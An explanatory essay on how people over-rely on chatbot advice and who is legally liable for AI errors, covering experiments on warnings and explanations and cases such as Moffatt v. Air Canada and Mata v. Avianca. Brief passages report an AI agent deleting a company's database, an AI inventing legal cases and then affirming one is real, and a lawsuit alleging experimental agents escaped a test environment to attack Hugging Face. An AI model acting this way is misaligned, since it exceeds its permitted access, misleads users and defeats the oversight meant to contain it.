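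In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. Some students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students switched diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

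This is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. Students rejected about 85 per cent of the advice even without the warning, so there was little reliance left to reduce. The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from the warning halving the odds of a switch to more than doubling them.

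Even extensive training in AI doesn't fully protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse on six invented cases than those who received error-free suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show how much the course helped.

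A warning did help in one experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and then answered again. The first group saw plain advice. The second group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The third group's advice had red or pink highlighting on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument for an answer, but not the answer itself.

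The following figures are for reasoning questions on which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With improbable words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

With the reminder, people followed less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the correct advice. The reminder was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio between the two. Highlighting and implied answers made people follow less of the wrong advice, but apparently also less of the correct advice.

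The reminder didn't significantly improve this ratio for the beans, probably because people can check an argument about a reasoning question by rereading the question but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Chance may also have played a part, since the researchers made many comparisons and this result only just reached significance.

Each participant also saw only two reasoning questions, so the reminder was still new. Bo and colleagues caution that people may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers may have done with the letters on their GPS receiver.

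### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation might be more useful than a warning, because it gives the user something to examine. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), with 308 people and twelve yes-or-no questions based on surprising facts from children's books. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant answered eight questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither.

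| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or links, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

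Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no links, 71 per cent of participants said they probably would if there was no explanation, compared with 28 per cent if there was one.

AI explanations may do more harm than good for people who are still learning a subject. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones were not significantly better than no explanation (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, 2026).

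Kim and colleagues also recorded whether participants opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened at least one for every answer that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them. Most people who opened a link still got the question wrong, and some may not have found the relevant passage on the page.

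These links were also unusually good, as they all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links, so bad links could do harm even if nobody opens them.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said that they never verified answers. Both results can be true, since someone who checks one answer in twenty wouldn't say that they never verify.

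Sometimes an explanation contains evidence that the answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, not two-thirds. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer in this way. People accepted 69.7 per cent of these answers, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

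The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Still, about seven in ten people accepted an answer they could have refuted from the same paragraph. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

### Wording that admits doubt

In Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Half of the answers shown to one group began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those shown to another group began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

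| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Across all the questions, the first-person wording raised accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. The smaller gain from the impersonal wording could be due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw either wording did much worse than people without AI.

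The AI's answers seem to have replaced people's own searches. Among people without AI, 93 per cent said they had based their answers on an internet search, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. Uncertain wording restored only a little of the lost checking. In the first-person group, the share was 34 per cent for answers worded as uncertain and 23 per cent for the rest.

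The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so an uncertain answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. In the group with impersonal wording, these expressions raised people's accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent when the AI was right. On these figures, such a phrase improves accuracy only if more than about 43 per cent of the answers that carry it are wrong, so adding one to every answer from a fairly accurate chatbot would make its users less accurate.

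The phrases should therefore appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people's estimates of the answers' accuracy were closer to their actual accuracy when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence.

Confidence labels can be ambiguous even when they give a number instead of a phrase. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took this to mean that the answer had an 85 per cent chance of being correct, others that 85 per cent of its content was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so the label would discourage that user from checking it.

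### Answering before seeing the advice

People who have already worked out their own answer can compare it with the AI's. They can also use a rough estimate, which takes little effort and helps them catch large errors, but rarely small ones. For example, someone who charges £21 an hour for 48 hours' work should expect a total of about £1,000. If they type 480 instead of 48, the calculator will display 10,080, which is obviously too much. But if they type 22 instead of 21, it will display 1,056, which is too close to the estimate to reveal the mistake.

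Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it missed the most important ingredient, such as the rice beside a curry.

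In the ordinary versions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the other three, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The main results combine those three versions, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first.

| Found the right ingredient to replace | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
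| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

On the meals where the AI was wrong, making people think raised their success rate by 19 points, more than tripling it, though people without any AI still did far better. Those meals were a quarter of the total, so the overall success rate should have risen by almost five points. It rose by only one, so people must have done somewhat worse on the meals where the AI was right.

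Answering before seeing the advice isn't enough to make people keep a correct answer, either. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, but when wrong advice contradicted their own answer, those given plain advice still switched to it more than half the time. The medical students also answered first and rarely switched, but they had studied their subject for years. Most of the people answering law-school questions had little reason to trust their first attempts, only 36 per cent of which were correct.

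### Making the check easier than the work

The earlier rule that a check is worth making when *e·d·L* > *c* helps to explain these differences. A general warning can only raise the user's estimate of *e*, the share of answers that are wrong, for every answer alike. A link lowers *c*, the time and effort a check takes. A visible contradiction raises the estimate of *e* for one answer and reduces *c* to a few seconds' reading. An explanation that merely sounds good lowers the estimate of *e* without making the answer any easier to check.

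If this is correct, explanations should help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes and simulated AI advice that was sometimes wrong. According to Welzel and Vincent's summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice, but only if the explanations make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

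The form of an explanation affects whether users check an AI's answer. Suppose an AI picks an exit from a maze and draws a line to it from the start. The user can trace the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If the AI instead describes the route in a long paragraph of left and right turns, following it may take as long as solving the maze unaided, and many people will accept the exit without checking.

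The same idea may explain why colour-marking helped in the car-search experiment but highlighting didn't clearly help in Bo and colleagues' study. Car buyers saw a particular measurement in red and could search for it again. The people answering reasoning questions saw coloured words scattered through an argument and were told not to consult outside sources. A word can also be improbable because the model could have used a synonym, so the colour didn't necessarily mark a weak point in the argument.

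Another way to direct attention is to tell users where a system tends to fail, as Cabrera and colleagues did in a 2023 study. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this helped people find the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately in all three fields tested. Buyers using the car-search tool, for example, might have been told that it often gives the cargo space with the rear seats up. They would then have known which number to check and could have trusted the rest. But somebody has to discover the pattern first, and it may no longer hold when the company replaces the model.

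### What the aids cost

Most of these aids slow people down. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links increased the average time per question from 0.9 to 1.4 minutes. Across all the answers with links, people who opened a link took about twice as long as those who didn't. In Bo and colleagues' bean task, people who had to work out the implied answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who were given the answer directly.

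Users also tend to dislike aids that require more effort from them. All three of Bo and colleagues' aids lowered people's ratings of how helpful the advice was. In the medical experiment, first-person expressions of doubt improved accuracy the most but made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the system expressed no doubt. Participants liked Theta's explanations even when the answers were wrong. They rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 with an explanation alone and 3.90 with links alone, although they accepted fewer wrong answers with links. A company that chooses between these designs by customer satisfaction will probably choose one with which users miss more errors.

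The least visible drawback of these aids is that people reject some correct answers, and it grows as models improve. Most of these experiments used answers that were wrong about half the time, a higher error rate than today's best chatbots usually have on ordinary questions. Theta's figures give a rough idea of the difference this makes, assuming people would respond the same way to a more reliable chatbot. None of these experiments tested that assumption.

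| What came with the answer | Users' accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | If it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Links | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and links | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Links alone work slightly better than links with an explanation when the AI is right half the time. When it is right 95 per cent of the time, adding the explanation is clearly better because it leads people to accept more of the many correct answers. Even with the explanation, users would do much worse than if they accepted every answer, though the surprising facts in this experiment probably made them reject more correct answers than usual.

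Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight. If the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, leaving out the explanation would make users reject about 62 more correct answers per 1,000 questions and accept about 4.4 fewer wrong ones. Leaving it out would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 14 times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is unlikely for trivia about Brazil but quite possible for the dose of a blood-pressure drug, since a patient who wrongly rejects the chatbot's answer may lose only the time it takes to ask a pharmacist.

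## Air Canada's chatbot and the law on who answers for an error

When nobody catches a product's error in time, the law decides who bears the loss. Two early disputes over chatbots had opposite outcomes. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer who had trusted its chatbot, while a court penalized two lawyers after one of them had trusted ChatGPT.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot offered

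Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, quotes the chatbot's reply, which invited customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

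The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

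Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports later attributed it to the airline. The airline's own wording was also a weak defence, since companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

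Having the correct information on another page didn't help Air Canada's case either. The airline never explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt could have followed the link in a few seconds, but Rivers found it reasonable not to.

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't submit them, so the decision leaves open whether clearer terms could have protected it. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages, with the rest being interest and fees. The damages seem to be $10 too low because of an error that nobody caught. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, but the calculation uses $1,630.36.

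A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. This one also provides little evidence about language models, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

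In *Mata v. Avianca*, the passenger Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. The airline argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he asked ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine", for cases that supported his client. ChatGPT generated them, and Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the resulting document after reading it only for style and grammar.

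*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the federal judge's account, shows that the lawyers had many chances to catch the error. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up cases. He searched for one called *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and cited it anyway, thinking it might be unpublished. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. In the *Varghese* excerpt, a claim over one man's death turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and the reply was yes.

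Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, anyone who submits a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself. He indicated that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca raised it. He found bad faith because they had avoided learning the truth and had misled the court, so the penalty was for more than failing to check. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that the two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and notify their client and every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

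Penalties have since become heavier. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark lawsuit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed two more documents with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. The lawyer later had to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

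Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of such cases. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database misses false citations that nobody noticed. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, given how few cases there are.

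Users still need to check the output of a specialist product they pay for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found that most of the US cases in the database involved people representing themselves. Rule 11 applies to them as well as to lawyers, though what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. They often can't afford a lawyer or a research service. Anyone can find out whether a case exists, but judging whether a real case supports an argument takes legal knowledge that they may not have.

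### Who passed the error on

In both disputes, the party that lost had presented a chatbot's output to someone else.

| | *Moffatt* | *Mata* |
|---|---|---|
| Who offered the output, and to whom? | Air Canada, to a customer | The lawyers, to a court |
| Who could have checked it? | Air Canada, against its own policy, or the customer, by following a link | The lawyers, by looking up each case |
| Who had a duty to check? | Air Canada | The lawyers |
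| Who else bore the cost? | The customer, until the ruling | The other side, the court and possibly the client |

Moffatt could have checked too, and more easily than Schwartz, so the ability to check doesn't by itself determine who answers for an error. But Air Canada was describing its own rules, and it could have corrected the chatbot once and fixed the error for every later customer. The lawyers were professionals who vouched for their document to a judge, who has to be able to trust that the cases in it exist.

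Suppose Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's refunds and received the same wrong answer. The answer wouldn't have come from the airline, so a claim against it would almost certainly have failed. A claim against OpenAI would have been harder to win than Moffatt's real claim, because OpenAI doesn't set Air Canada's fares and warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The experiments described earlier suggest that such general warnings do little to change behaviour, but a warning can still help a company argue that the user shouldn't have relied on the answer.

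### Product, service or speech

How a court classifies an AI system affects what an injured person has to prove. With a *product*, such as a ladder, they generally have to prove that a defect caused their injury, but not always that the maker was careless. With a *service*, such as an accountant's advice, they usually have to prove a lack of reasonable care, as Moffatt did. If the court treats the output as *speech*, the US First Amendment may protect it, and claims over its content become much harder to win.

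In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. Two people had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. A chatbot's answer about mushrooms could be compared to either, since it consists of words, as a book does, but a user may follow it as directly as a pilot follows a chart.

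Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the model's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

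Conway's distinction works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to a hallucination, where the error is in the words and the cause is partly in the design. A person who took the wrong dose of a medicine might argue that the chatbot should have linked to a source or declined to answer. The company might reply that the complaint is really about a false sentence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was at fault. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the person shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective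 product safe.

However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt. The preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product, which could revive the argument over mushrooms and charts. Compensation may be lower if the injured person was also at fault, which can include failing to check.

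### Why a software agent isn't a legal agent

In law, an *agent* is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. An estate agent who sells a house within the owner's instructions can bind the owner to the sale. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American summary of this law, under which the principal must agree that the agent will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent must agree to do so. The agent also owes the principal loyalty.

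A software agent can buy a plane ticket, but it can't consent to a legal relationship, owe a duty or pay damages. The traveller who uses it may still be bound by the purchase, because the law can treat the program as a tool the traveller used, like a pen or a website.

Kolt argues that the comparison with human agents is still useful because it reveals familiar problems. An agent often knows things its principal doesn't, and instructions never cover everything. Kolt's example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, and whether it may hand work to other agents. A company would manage a human employee through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on software that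 makes decisions people can't interpret and acts too fast and too often for them to follow.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree about many of the problems but look for different solutions. They treat agency law as a list of harms and ask how engineers could prevent them. One answer is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. A shop's API can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas from a customer's agent. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science. An AI travel agent trained this way wouldn't favour hotels that paid its developer.

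The deletion of PocketOS's database supports part of this argument but exposes a weakness in it. The hosting company's API could have stopped the agent but carried out the command at once. An API blocks only the commands its designers chose to block, and if they chose badly, a court still has to decide whether the user, the agent's developer or the hosting company should pay.

### California rules out blaming the AI

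Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the California Legislature added through a bill called AB 316.

The ban was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gives Air Canada as an example of a company that had tried such a defence, but the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about how an AI system behaved. They said a defendant might need such evidence to address causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other parties. The final law expressly lets defendants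 raise all three issues.

AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's files. The company can't simply blame the agent, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the customer had given the agent far too much access. A court could then divide the responsibility, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and its driver. The word "used" means the ban also covers businesses and individuals who use someone else's agent.

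Foreseeability will probably be the main point of dispute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), notes that systems which learn can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply the usual rules to them. Much depends on how precisely a defendant has to foresee the harm. Any airline could predict that a chatbot would sometimes get a policy wrong, even though nobody could have predicted the exact wording of a mistake about bereavement fares.

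California is making a similar argument on a much larger scale in a suit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of an inadequately secured test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that this was entirely foreseeable. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

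### A duty to let people oversee the system

Liability rules mostly apply after someone is harmed. The EU's AI Act sets requirements in advance for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

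These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The start date is now 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator showed. Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule requires an actual check, but both people could still make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

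### Between a tool and a person

Some lawyers and legislators have considered giving AI systems a legal status of their own. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, make contracts and be sued, although they have no minds. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission did not adopt the idea.

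Several companies may have contributed to an AI agent's mistake, including the developer of the model, the seller of the agent and the business that used it. Finding out which was at fault can cost more than the claim is worth. Treating the agent as a legal person with its own money is attractive because the victim could simply sue the agent.

But the owner would decide how much money the agent had. Suppose a delivery company registers each of its robots as a person with £20,000, and one of them injures a pedestrian who needs £500,000 for care. The pedestrian could collect only £20,000 from the robot, and the company might owe nothing. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use electronic personhood to avoid liability in this way. The California Senate committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who wants to stop those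 who profit from AI escaping liability for the harm it does.

Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, but it would also remove much of the reason for personhood. Many countries require car insurance, so victims have someone to claim from even though cars are not treated as persons.

Other proposals borrow from the law on people without making the AI a person. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis suggested treating some algorithms as employees of the company that controls and benefits from them, so that the company would answer for their mistakes as it does for its staff's. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law regard AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Courts would judge a system's conduct by the standard of reasonable care, not by intent, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

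Both proposals address the difficulty that many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, when it is doubtful whether a program knows or intends anything. They also keep the cost with those who can make the system safer. Personhood would be worth reconsidering if an AI system could hold substantial assets that its owner couldn't withdraw, or if it had interests of its own that the law ought to protect. Neither was true of Air Canada's chatbot, and treating it as part of the website was enough to decide who should pay.
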